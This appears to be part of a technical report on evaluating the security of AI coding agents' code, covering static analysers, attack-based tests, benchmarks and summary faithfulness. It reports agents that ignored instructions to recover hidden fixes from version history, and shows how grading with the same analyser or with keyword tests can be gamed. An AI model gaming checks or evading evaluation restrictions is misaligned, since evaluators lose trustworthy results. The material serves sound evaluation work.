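In the first experiment, agents wrote a new web service in a project that already held up to five others. The new service didn't depend on the existing ones, which came in a secure and an insecure version. There were 96 tasks (24 services in each of four programming frameworks), and an answer succeeded if it worked and withstood a set of attacks. Compared with having no existing services in the project, insecure ones lowered the success rate of three agents by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

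The second experiment used 20 places in real C and C++ projects that had once contained a memory-safety flaw. The researchers removed the code there, described what it should do, and had five agents write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. When the similar code lacked the check, the agents' success rates were 25 to 49 percentage points lower, with an average drop of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

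The 35.4 and the 3.4 aren't directly comparable, because the larger figure compares bad examples with good ones and the smaller compares bad examples with none. In the first experiment, the gap between bad examples and none is 7.8 points. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks, since the agents had to read the surrounding C and C++ code to complete the function but could ignore the neighbouring services. The sample is also small, and the researchers chose its 20 places because similar code existed nearby.

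Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the C and C++ gap to 39–55 points. A general reminder about security narrowed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still dropped from 100% to 68% when the nearby code was insecure.

The agents often knew enough to identify the flaws they had introduced. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents named the right flaw in 69.9% of cases. They rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning in 11.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a good argument for a separate review step. But the researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the 69.9% figure doesn't measure how often the agents would report a nonexistent bug in sound code.

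### How a static analyser works

A static analyser examines source code without running it. It parses the code into a tree, in which each function call and each of its arguments is a separate node, and then looks for risky patterns. Bandit, a free analyser for Python, runs security checks over this tree. Semgrep covers many languages, and its rules resemble the code they match.

The ticket's new function passes the uploaded archive to `tarfile.extractall`, and Bandit has a check for that call. Whether the alarm is correct depends on the Python version. The service runs Python 3.12, in which `extractall` by default writes each file wherever its stored path leads, so the code is open to tar-slip. In Python 3.14, the call by default refuses files that would land outside the chosen folder, so a rule that ignores the version will raise a false alarm there.

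More advanced analysers also track data. CodeQL, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes it, converts the source code into a database that includes graphs of how data moves, and then runs a query for each type of weakness. On the ticket, such a query would work in four steps:

1. Mark the places where untrusted data enters the program, here the customer's upload.
2. Follow that data through variables and function calls until it reaches the import function.
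3. Look for a check on the way that makes the data safe, such as the old function's test of each path.
4. Raise an alarm if the data reaches a dangerous use, here `extractall`, without passing such a check.

This method can tell the new function from the old one if the analyser recognises the old check as a check. An analyser with an incomplete list of checks would flag both functions, and one with an incomplete list of entry points would miss the flaw.

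Some flaws have no pattern in the code that a scanner could match. If the import function let any customer load invoices into any other customer's account, every line might look normal, because the rule against it exists only in the company's intentions. In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on code for a set of deliberately risky tasks, and neither tool ever reported missing authorisation.

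### Two common scores

Evaluators usually report the share of changes with at least one confirmed finding, or the number of confirmed findings per thousand changed lines. A finding is confirmed when a person, or a test that runs an attack, has shown that the flaw is real. Many published figures include unconfirmed findings. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports a Bandit finding in 49 of 322 accepted changes (15.3%), but most of these were discouraged coding practices rather than serious vulnerabilities.

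Which agent looks safer can depend on whether vulnerabilities are measured per change or per line of code. Suppose two agents each complete ten tasks and introduce one vulnerability, but the first writes 500 lines and the second writes 2,000. Both have a vulnerability in 10% of their changes. Per thousand lines, however, the first has two vulnerabilities and the second has 0.5, so the second appears four times safer only because it wrote more code. The percentage of changes with a vulnerability is also limited, because it counts a change with ten vulnerabilities the same as a change with one.

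The unit of counting may partly explain why comparisons with human programmers disagree. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) counts by line and reports 1.14 times as many Semgrep security findings in agents' code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counts by pull request and finds no type of weakness that is more common in agents' work overall. Passwords and keys were written into the code in 0.9% of agents' pull requests, against 2.2% of people's. The two studies also used different samples, so the unit may not explain the whole difference.

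Total vulnerability counts can also mislead. In *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), 98.53% of agents' pull requests that drew no discussion left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, but that figure would include any that fixed one vulnerability and introduced another. In *SWE-chat*, two Semgrep rules produced 46% of all introduced findings. One of them, which alone produced 33%, flags version labels in automated build scripts, which someone could later point at different code. An agent that stopped using these labels would look much safer even if its application code were no more secure.

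Scan results depend on the tool as well as the agent. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL reported 37 types of weakness in generated C and C++ code, while Snyk Code reported 10 in the same code. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found that Bandit passed 9.9% of the programs written by the small model Qwen3-4B, while Semgrep passed 32.7%. Both figures are low because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of these tools raised an alarm.

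An agent that uses an analyser while it works needs to be graded by something other than that analyser. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, fed analysers' alerts to models that were writing code for the RiskyPy tasks. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an independent judge confirmed a significant gain in working, secure programs in only two of the 12. If a team lets its agent run Bandit and then scores it with Bandit, the score will mostly measure how well the agent clears Bandit's alerts.

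### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's recall is the share of real vulnerabilities it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Precision depends partly on how common vulnerabilities are.

Suppose an analyser checks 1,000 changes, of which 100 are vulnerable. It catches 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. Its recall is 60% and its false alarm rate is 10%, but only 60 of its 150 alarms are right, so its precision is 40%. If only 20 of the 1,000 changes were vulnerable, the same analyser would catch 12 and wrongly flag 98, and its precision would fall to about 11%.

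False alarms also hide improvement. In the first case, the analyser flags 15% of changes when 10% are vulnerable. If the agent improved until only 5% were vulnerable, the analyser would flag 30 vulnerable changes and 95 sound ones out of 1,000, or 12.5%. The score would fall by only a sixth even though the share of vulnerable changes had halved. If people check each alarm, they can remove the false ones but not recover the vulnerabilities the analyser missed, so the confirmed share in the first case would be 6% instead of the true 10%. A team that knows the analyser's error rates can correct for both kinds of error.

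### Measured accuracy on generated code

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers label 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o, then compared the labels with two analysers' reports. Lunghi and colleagues compared alerts from Bandit and Semgrep with separate security verdicts on three benchmarks. The verdicts came from security tests for SecEvalPlus, attacks on the running program for BaxBench, and an LLM judge for RiskyPy. The table gives their results for working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of their three models.

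| Code | Analyser | Share vulnerable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 39% | 67% | 34% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| SecEvalPlus | Bandit or Semgrep | 62% | 75% | 4% |
| BaxBench | Bandit or Semgrep | 41% | 39% | 32% |
| RiskyPy | Bandit or Semgrep | 46% | 48% | 94% |

Precision is hard to interpret without knowing the share of all programs that are vulnerable. On BaxBench, a program with an alert was slightly less likely to be exploitable than a program picked at random. The most frequent alert there was for a network setting that the task required. Recall is high on RiskyPy because it is built from tasks that tend to trigger alerts, and the analysers flagged about 90% of the working programs, whether or not they were vulnerable.

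A scanner's overall pass rate can be accurate even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Semgrep passed 60% of Firouzi and Ghafari's programs, and the reviewers passed 61%. But Semgrep missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs, and the rates were close only because it also flagged a similar number of secure ones. Counting only the programs that both analysers flagged raised precision to 76% but lowered recall to 30%.

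The shares of vulnerable code in the table are high because the benchmarks consist of tasks where a weakness is likely. The study that made the problem widely known also used such tasks. In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and found that roughly 40% of its completions were vulnerable, as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri recount. People still quote this figure, but it comes from an old model on risky tasks, not from the everyday changes of a current agent.

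### Language models as code reviewers

An LLM reviewer can look for flaws without needing a rule for each one. It can read a change, open related files and explain how an attack would work. On the ticket, it could flag that the new function lacks the path check the old one had.

Yang and colleagues gave eight models 265 real changes to C, C++ and Rust projects, each of which contained a known vulnerability. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%, and all eight models missed 23 of the vulnerabilities. The researchers credited a report only if it explained the actual cause. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged the right file but gave a wrong reason. A comparable mistake with the ticket's import function would be objecting that it doesn't scan for viruses. A grader that checked only the location would have counted these reports as correct.

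Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, who work at Airbnb, tested models on the company's past vulnerabilities. After the researchers tuned its instructions, GPT-5.5 found 57% of 40 vulnerabilities in the pull requests that had introduced them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at searching a whole code base, where it found 69% of 49 vulnerabilities. With so few cases, the uncertainty is wide (42% to 72% for GPT-5.5 and 56% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6).

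Recall doesn't measure false alarms. Yang and colleagues had no complete list of the flaws in each change, so a report that didn't match the known flaw might still have been correct. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) uses F1, which combines precision and recall, on ten C# projects with 63 vulnerabilities. Three models, now old, scored 0.75 to 0.80, and three static analysers scored 0.26 to 0.55.

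None of these three studies set out to test reviewers on code written by agents, but two of them offer some related evidence. Sun and colleagues' agents recognised their own flaws in 69.9% of cases, and Lunghi and colleagues checked their LLM judge against two experienced engineers. The engineers labelled 50 generated programs as secure or not, and agreed with each other on only 33 (66%, kappa 0.36). The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, which is as well as could be expected given how often the engineers disagreed.

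Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers, by contrast, reached a kappa of 0.94. They looked for one named weakness in each program, whereas the engineers had to decide whether a program contained any exploitable flaw. The narrower question is probably easier to answer consistently. A rubric for the ticket should therefore have a separate question for each type of weakness that the task makes likely, such as "Can an uploaded archive write outside the import folder?", rather than the general question "Is this code secure?"

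### Invented packages

Programs rely on packages, ready-made components that developers download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Installing one fails at first, but anyone can register the name and publish malware under it. The next developer who follows the model's suggestion will then install the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

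Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. The rate per answer ranged from 2.15% to 3.39%. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. In the 2024 study that Churilov repeated, commercial models had averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%.

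These names are hard to count correctly because some Python packages are installed under one name and used in code under another. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper mistook correct uses of these packages for invented names. Fixing this and other errors lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

Attackers don't seem to be rushing to register the invented package names. Within six months, real packages had appeared under about 1% of the names, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of those. Still, one of the packages carried malware, and the models also suggested at least 23 names whose earlier packages the registries had removed as malicious. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so registering one of these could reach users of several companies' products.

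Churilov tested models that answered in a single response. An agent that tries to install an invented package will usually notice that it doesn't exist, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation will succeed. A grader should therefore check every package that a change adds against the company's approved list, not just confirm that the name exists.

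## Testing generated code with attacks

Another way to grade code for security is to run it and attack it. If a specially built archive overwrites a file outside the import folder, the vulnerability is real, whatever a static analyser reports. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The agent receives a project and a task, and works until it considers the task finished.
2. The grader copies the agent's files into a clean environment, builds the program and starts it.
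3. Functional tests feed the program ordinary inputs and compare the results with what the task requires.
4. Security tests feed it hostile inputs and check whether the attack had any effect, such as creating a file where there should be none.

Evaluators hide the tests from the agent, which could otherwise write code that handles the test inputs and little else. Most tasks come from vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed in public, so evaluators must also hide the fixes. Endor Labs, which sells security software, reports that newer agents ignored instructions and recovered fixes from a project's version history. Careful evaluators delete that history, and some also cut off the agent's internet access.

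### An attack on the import function

For the ticket, a security test can build an archive whose only file has the stored path `../../evil.txt`, import it, and look for the file two folders up. In Python, with the testing tool pytest, it could look like this:

```python
import io, tarfile

def test_archive_cannot_escape(tmp_path):
    folder = tmp_path / "service" / "data" / "imports"
    folder.mkdir(parents=True)

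    upload = tmp_path / "upload.tar"
    with tarfile.open(upload, "w") as archive:
        member = tarfile.TarInfo("../../evil.txt")
        member.size = 4
        archive.addfile(member, io.BytesIO(b"evil"))

    try:
        import_invoices(upload, folder)
    except Exception:
        pass  # refusing the archive is a valid defence

    assert not (tmp_path / "service" / "evil.txt").exists()
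```

`tmp_path` is an empty folder that pytest creates for the test. The agent's new function fails because it writes `evil.txt` into the `service` folder, while the old function passes because it refuses such archives.

The test accepts any defence that works. A function may reject the whole archive, skip the one file, or drop the dots and store `evil.txt` inside the import folder. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also accepts different defences. One of its tests requests the file `../../etc/passwd` from a program. Two models' programs passed, one by refusing the request and the other by working out where the path led and checking that it stayed within the permitted folder. A third joined the requested path to the permitted folder with Python's `os.path.join`, which discards the folder when the requested path is absolute. That program failed because it listed the contents of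 `/usr/bin` when given an absolute path.

The test also checks the disk rather than the function's return value. Patir and colleagues describe two programs that respond identically to a hostile path, returning nothing and exiting normally, even though one opened the file before failing and the other refused to open it. An import function could likewise report an error after writing `evil.txt`.

This test accepts any error as a refusal, so a function that crashes on every archive passes. The grader therefore also needs a functional test that imports an ordinary archive and checks that the invoices arrive.

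### Three rates

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks. Let F_i be 1 if its code for task i passes all the functional tests and 0 otherwise, and let S_i be the same for the security tests. Then:

functional rate = (F_1 + … + F_N) / N

secure rate = (S_1 + … + S_N) / N

functional-and-secure rate = (F_1 × S_1 + … + F_N × S_N) / N

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts behind these rates for Claude Fable 5 on 450 tasks. Its code passed both kinds of test on 113 tasks, only the functional tests on 297, only the security tests on 1, and neither on 39. The functional rate is therefore 91.1% (410/450), the secure rate is 25.3% (114/450), and the functional-and-secure rate is 25.1% (113/450). Of the 410 working programs, 113 (27.6%) were secure.

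The secure rate means little on its own, because code that does nothing passes. Wu and colleagues checked for this by submitting 762 candidate tasks with the code still missing. Eight wrongly earned credit, mostly because nobody can attack a service that doesn't start, and the researchers dropped the vulnerabilities involved. They also counted a test suite that could not run as a failure, which helps explain why Claude Fable 5's secure rate is barely higher than its functional-and-secure rate.

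On DualGauge, a benchmark built by Patir and colleagues, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort wrote secure Python programs for 34.5% of the tasks and working ones for 38.6%, but programs that were both for only 14.8%. More than half of its secure programs didn't work. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) warns that emphasizing security can lead a model to remove logic that the task requires.

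### How the Last Secure Code Benchmark works

Wu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba built their benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records, and 35 come from Java applications that five security experts wrote based on flaws in their own companies' code. The 150 vulnerabilities cover seven programming languages and 24 CWE types.

Each vulnerability becomes three tasks of different scope, for a total of 450 tasks. In the smallest, the agent rewrites only the functions that contained the flaw (a median of 94 lines). In the middle one, it rewrites the whole files (480 lines), and in the largest, it rebuilds a large part of the project (2,480 lines).

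The agent works from a specification that describes what the code should do and never mentions security. Qwen3.8-Max, a model from Alibaba, drafted the specifications from the vulnerable code without seeing the fix, because a writer who has seen the fix tends to reveal it. A second agent, which did have the fix, reworded every statement to be true of both the vulnerable and the fixed version, and the experts then checked the result. For the ticket, the specification could say that the function unpacks a customer's invoices into the import folder, but it would not say what to do with a path that leads outside that folder.

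The researchers also tested the tests, using code whose quality they already knew:

| Code | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original version with the vulnerability | Must pass | Must fail |
| Version with the developers' fix | Must pass | Must pass |
| Vulnerable version with the fix pasted in as comments | Not the point of this check | Must fail |
| Project with the code still missing | Must fail | Must fail |

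The check with comments was there because of a flaw in many of the tests from CVE-Factory, the existing collection that supplied the public vulnerabilities. Those tests searched the source text for a keyword or an error message instead of attacking the running program. On the ticket, such a test might search for `realpath`, a Python function that works out where a path leads. An agent could pass by adding the comment "check with realpath later", and the hostile archive would still get through. Wu and colleagues found a real test that accepted vulnerable code once it contained a single extra comment. They had the experts rewrite both sets of tests for every vulnerability they took from the collection.

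The experts wrote these tests with help from Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six models evaluated. It came third on the functional-and-secure rate, and the researchers see no sign that it had an advantage. This is only mildly reassuring, since nobody knows where it would have placed on tests written with a different model.

### Working code with the vulnerability still in it

Each model had one attempt at each task. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the other five ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The last column of the table shows a second run of four of the models, in which the researchers added one sentence about security to every task.

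| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Functional and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | Not run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | Not run |

Kimi-K3 had the highest functional rate but the lowest functional-and-secure rate, so a company that chose its model by functional tests alone would have picked the worst one for security. The two leaders differ by only two tasks out of 450, which is too few to rank them. Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, so part of its shortfall comes from refusals rather than vulnerable code.

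Success on one task was weak evidence that a model had understood the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 had the best record of the six models, but it secured all three versions of the same vulnerability in only 18 of 150 cases (12%). On 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the models produced secure code.

Larger tasks lowered every model's functional rate, but their effect on security was mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol's functional-and-secure rate rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code may reproduce the original flawed version, whereas an agent writing a whole module chooses its own checks. This would fit the evidence that agents copy vulnerabilities from nearby code, but the researchers did not test the explanation, and it doesn't explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's decline.

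The type of weakness made a much bigger difference. Over all six models, the functional-and-secure rate was 34.3% for memory safety, 24.3% for path and file handling (the ticket's family), and 0.7% (one success in 144 attempts) for information exposure, in which a program reveals data it should keep private. Memory-safety checks sit beside the code they protect, and a careful programmer adds them anyway, for example by testing whether a list is empty before reading its first item. To prevent information exposure, the agent has to realise which data is secret and who will see the output.

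One of the failures closely resembles the ticket. Kimi-K3 had to rewrite the part of a Java service that imports configuration files from a ZIP archive. While testing, it found and fixed a bug that made the code report success for a corrupt archive, and its own 33 checks all passed. The code also passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but all four attacks succeeded. The code read the uploaded text with a library's default parser, which creates any Java object that the text names, including one that writes files on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe parser and passed. None of Kimi-K3's checks used a hostile archive, and the agent on the ticket likewise tried only an ordinary 60 MB archive.

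### What one sentence about security changed

The sentence in the second run asked the agent to meet the functional requirements while keeping the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. It raised the functional-and-secure rate by 21.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.9 for GLM-5.3 and 15.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No model's functional rate changed by more than 3.2 points.

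The reminder had no technical content, so the three models that improved must already have been able to write the additional secure programs. They hadn't done so because nobody had asked them to. The gains are equivalent to between 23% and 33% of the tasks on which these models had at first written working but vulnerable code.

Most of the vulnerable programs are still unexplained. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that worked but failed the security tests on about 41% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues take such failures as a sign that the models lack the necessary knowledge. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because an agent can know a defence and not notice that a particular piece of code needs it.

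Telling the agent which weakness to avoid should help separate these explanations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4. With their standard instructions, which included a general security reminder, the agent's functional-and-secure rate was 11.8%. Naming the exact type of weakness raised the rate to only 15.1%, which suggests that this model often couldn't build the right defence even when it knew what to defend against.

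The agent also had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list before writing any code. It picked about seven types per task, although most tasks involved only one. On tasks where its code worked but was insecure, its picks included only 56% of the relevant types, so it often failed to identify the weakness at all.

Other evidence suggests that agents know about security flaws but apply that knowledge badly. Patir and colleagues examined ten programs that had failed to control hostile input and found that nine contained a defence, such as a list of forbidden characters, that didn't cover the attack used. In Sun and colleagues' study of copied vulnerabilities, agents asked about their own flawed code usually named the right flaw.

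On balance, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max write much of their vulnerable code because they don't apply what they know unless prompted. The rest probably comes from a mixture of unnoticed dangers, incomplete defences and real ignorance, but no experiment has measured the share of each. The discouraging result from naming the weakness comes from a 2025 model, so it may not hold for current ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems more to lack the necessary skill. The experts who reviewed its failures found basic gaps, including validation code that did not validate anything.

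A team that runs its own tests should use the same instructions its agent will have when deployed. GPT-5.6 Sol would look almost twice as secure in a test with the reminder as in one without it.

### SusVibes and DualGauge

Zhao and colleagues call their benchmark SusVibes. Like the Last Secure Code Benchmark, it removes code from real projects that once had a vulnerability, but it covers only Python and always requires the agent to write a whole feature. DualGauge gives the agent no existing code. The rates in the table come from each benchmark's original paper, and the best functional result and the best functional-and-secure result may come from different agents.

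| | Last Secure Code Benchmark | SusVibes | DualGauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 450, from 150 vulnerabilities | 186 | 307, each in three languages |
| What the agent starts from | A project with code removed | A Python project with a feature removed | A description in words |
| Security reminder in the main runs | No | Yes | No |
| Who or what decides whether an attack succeeded | A program | A program | An LLM judge |
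| Best functional rate | 91.3% | 57.0% | 46.7% (Python) |
| Best functional-and-secure rate | 25.1% | 12.9% | 24.3% (Python) |

To build a SusVibes task, Zhao and colleagues found a code change that fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before it, and removed the whole feature. An AI agent then used the removed code to write a request for the feature, and the agent under test has to rebuild it. In one task from Django, a web framework, the agent had to write a function that checks passwords. Claude Sonnet 4's version gave the right answers but returned immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames existed.

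The security tests in SusVibes come from the developers who fixed the vulnerabilities. Five software engineers reviewed the tests and found that 6.5% checked for details of the original fix instead of the security property. Another 44% checked the property but might reject some unusual secure solutions. The engineers revised the faulty tests, and 186 of the original 200 tasks remained.

The models in the SusVibes paper date from 2025, but Endor Labs has run newer ones on the 200-task version. In March 2026, Codex with GPT-5.4 had a functional rate of 62.6% and a functional-and-secure rate of 17.3%. Hyrax (2026), another software vendor, reports that Endor Labs' best result by June came from the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5, with rates of 84.9% and 24.0%.

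Endor Labs' later figures don't support the claim it made when announcing its leaderboard, that agents weren't getting better at writing safe code. Claude Sonnet 4 has a functional rate of 55.3% and a functional-and-secure rate of 7.8%, so about 14% of its working code was secure. GPT-5.5 in Cursor has a functional-and-secure rate of 24.0%, and about 28% of its working code was secure. The software around the two models may account for some of the difference, but the uncertainty Endor Labs reports for its scores, 2 to 3 points, is too small to explain the rise from 7.8% to 24.0%.

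DualGauge's low functional-and-secure rates partly measure how well models guess the expected format. Its descriptions specify no function names or file formats, so models have to guess how the tests will call their code and what form the output should take. In 14 of 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined, the output had the wrong form, and the underlying computation was not the problem.

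DualGauge's LLM judge, GPT-5 nano, reads a record of what the program did during an attack and decides whether the attack succeeded. Its verdicts matched human labels well overall (F1 0.895), though less well on the few cases of code and SQL injection. Two stronger judges did about equally well. The judge has a narrow task because it is given both the attack and the outcome that the program must prevent.

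### The same model in different agents

Both SusVibes and DualGauge show that the software around a model affects the security of its code. On SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 produced code that was both functional and secure on 11.8% of tasks in each of two research agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, but on only 5.9% in Claude Code, partly because less of its code worked there. Zhao and colleagues also compared the agents using only tasks that every agent had completed. Averaged over four models, the share of secure solutions was 23.3% for SWE-agent, 20.1% for OpenHands and 17.4% for Claude Code.

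The difference was larger on DualGauge. Codex and OpenHands both used GPT-5.4, yet their functional-and-secure rates, averaged over the three languages, were 15.6% and 6.4%. OpenHands spent more than half of its actions on routine steps such as listing folders, searching for instruction files and updating its task list. These steps make sense in a large project but achieve nothing in an empty folder. OpenHands also wrote its own tests and stopped once the code passed them, even if they didn't cover the attack.

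An agent can do worse than its model alone. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7.4% when it answered directly and 2.8% inside Claude Code. Patir and colleagues limit this finding to tasks without existing code, where an agent has no project to explore and no tests to run. A DualGauge score would therefore be weak evidence of how well the agent handles the ticket, where it works in the service's own code.

### What a passed test leaves open

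Sun and colleagues describe test results as an upper bound on security, because no set of tests covers every hostile input. If the agent on the ticket repaired its function by refusing any path that contains two dots, the function would pass the `evil.txt` test, but other attacks would each need their own test. A file with the absolute path `/app/settings.py` would still overwrite part of the service, and an archive that creates a link to an outside folder and then writes through the link might do the same.

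Most benchmarks also test for only one vulnerability per task. *MACGen* (2026) points this out about CWEval, an earlier benchmark with separate functional and security tests. The Last Secure Code Benchmark has an average of 6.8 security tests for each vulnerability, but a program can pass them all and still contain a different flaw. Running a static analyser as well can reveal some of these other flaws.

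A failed test is much stronger evidence, provided it records the effect of a real attack. If `evil.txt` appears outside the import folder, the function is vulnerable. But a test that only checks whether the code calls a particular helper function can fail a secure program, which is why the engineers' review of SusVibes mattered.

### Why the rates don't describe ordinary work

Three-quarters of what agents wrote in the Last Secure Code Benchmark was vulnerable or broken, but that share does not apply to everything agents write. Wu and colleagues chose especially dangerous types of vulnerabilities. From the public collection, they took the hardest cases in each language, judged by the size of the fix and of the project. Many everyday changes, such as correcting the wording of an error message, give an agent no opportunity to introduce a vulnerability.

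Suppose 5% of a company's tickets involve a danger like those in the benchmark, and its agent leaves 70% of these vulnerable but handles all other tickets safely. Then 3.5% of all its changes would introduce a vulnerability. The benchmark helps estimate the 70% but not the 5%. To estimate the 5%, the company would have to randomly sample its own tickets and work out which ones an attacker could exploit.

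The rates also don't show that agents are worse than people. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a human programmer first wrote with a vulnerability, so the original programmers would score zero on its security tests. That score wouldn't be a fair measure of people, because the benchmark leaves out the features they wrote securely. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by reconstructing 105 situations in which developers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects.

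### Rules that nobody wrote down

These benchmarks arguably fail agents for breaking rules that nobody gave them. One task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark involves syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agent had to restore a small block of settings, including a password. The specification included these settings in the tool's reports but left open how to label each field for printing. All six models labelled the password like the fields around it, so it appeared in the reports. The correct version hides the password, but an agent could reasonably have read the specification as a request to print everything.

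The usual reply is that users leave such rules unstated too, as the customer and the staff did on the ticket. If agents were responsible only for dangers the user mentions, they would protect only users who know enough to mention them. Patir and colleagues add that their tests cover only attacks that no user would want to succeed, so the required result doesn't depend on who is using the program.

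This reply is convincing for the ticket's vulnerability, because no accounting service wants its customers to overwrite its code. It is fairly convincing for the password, despite the ambiguous specification. It is less convincing when the right rule depends on the business. Most services should stop one customer from importing invoices into another's account, but a service for bookkeepers might have to allow it. A test of that rule is fair only if the agent can find the rule in the project or ask someone. Wu and colleagues switched off the tools that let an agent ask a person questions, so an agent that would have asked had to guess.

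## Checking a summary against its source

Graders of faithfulness can check a summary against a written standard, its source, while graders of security sometimes have to guess which rules the code should obey. For the ticket, the source is the record of the run, including the customer's two messages.

A summary can be unfaithful even when it is true, just as it can be faithful while repeating a customer's mistake. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is right about water but unfaithful to the passage. If the agent writes on the ticket that the customer uses a Mac, and the record doesn't mention it, the claim is unsupported even if she does use one.

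Accepting outside knowledge as support can change which summaries score higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On science news, where a good summary explains technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone, but recovered when checked against outside knowledge. The researchers argue that people mostly add background on purpose, while models more often invent it.

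A case summary should be judged only against its source. A colleague reads it to learn what happened on the ticket, and she can't tell which facts came from somewhere else.

### Contradictions, additions and grey areas

Researchers call an unsupported claim an intrinsic error if it contradicts the source and an extrinsic error if it adds something the source doesn't contain. Bao and colleagues separate out two milder classes, benign and questionable.

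| Class | Meaning | Example from the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted (intrinsic) | Conflicts with the source | "I tested it with a 180 MB archive." (The test used 60 MB.) |
| Added (extrinsic) | Not in the source, doesn't follow from it and isn't common knowledge | "The customer confirmed that the import now works." |
| Benign | Not in the source, but common knowledge or simple reasoning supports it | "She uploaded a tar archive, which packs many files into one." |
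| Questionable | Readers disagree about whether it is an error | "She was annoyed at having to write again." |

Contradictions are easier to prove than additions. A grader can point to the line that gives 60 MB but has to search the whole record to show that the customer never confirmed anything.

A model's ranking can depend on whether benign additions count as errors. In FaithBench, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained a contradiction or a harmful addition, which placed it fourth of ten models. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign content, the rate rose to 84% and the model fell to joint seventh. Benign additions count as errors under this report's definition of faithful, because the source doesn't support them. But it does no harm to explain in the ticket what a tar archive is, so it makes sense to record such additions separately from invented events.

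People also agree less about borderline cases. The annotators' agreement, on a scale like Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for summaries that were either clean or clearly wrong, but fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate class.

### Checking claim by claim

The usual method has four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims, each of which can be right or wrong on its own.
2. For each claim, find the passages of the source that bear on it.
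3. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
4. Combine the decisions into a score for the whole summary.

Suppose the agent had written a different summary: "Customer wrote twice that invoice import fails above 50 MB, and asked for a refund. I rewrote the import function, raised the limit to 200 MB and credited 20 dollars."

| Claim | Relevant part of the record | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The customer wrote twice | Her two messages | 1 |
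| She reported that the import fails above 50 MB | Her messages | 1 |
| She asked for a refund | None | 0 |
| The agent rewrote the import function | The code change | 1 |
| It raised the limit to 200 MB | The code change | 1 |
| It credited 20 dollars | The entry in the billing system | 1 |

The average is 5/6, or 0.83. The strict rule takes the lowest value, so the summary scores 0.

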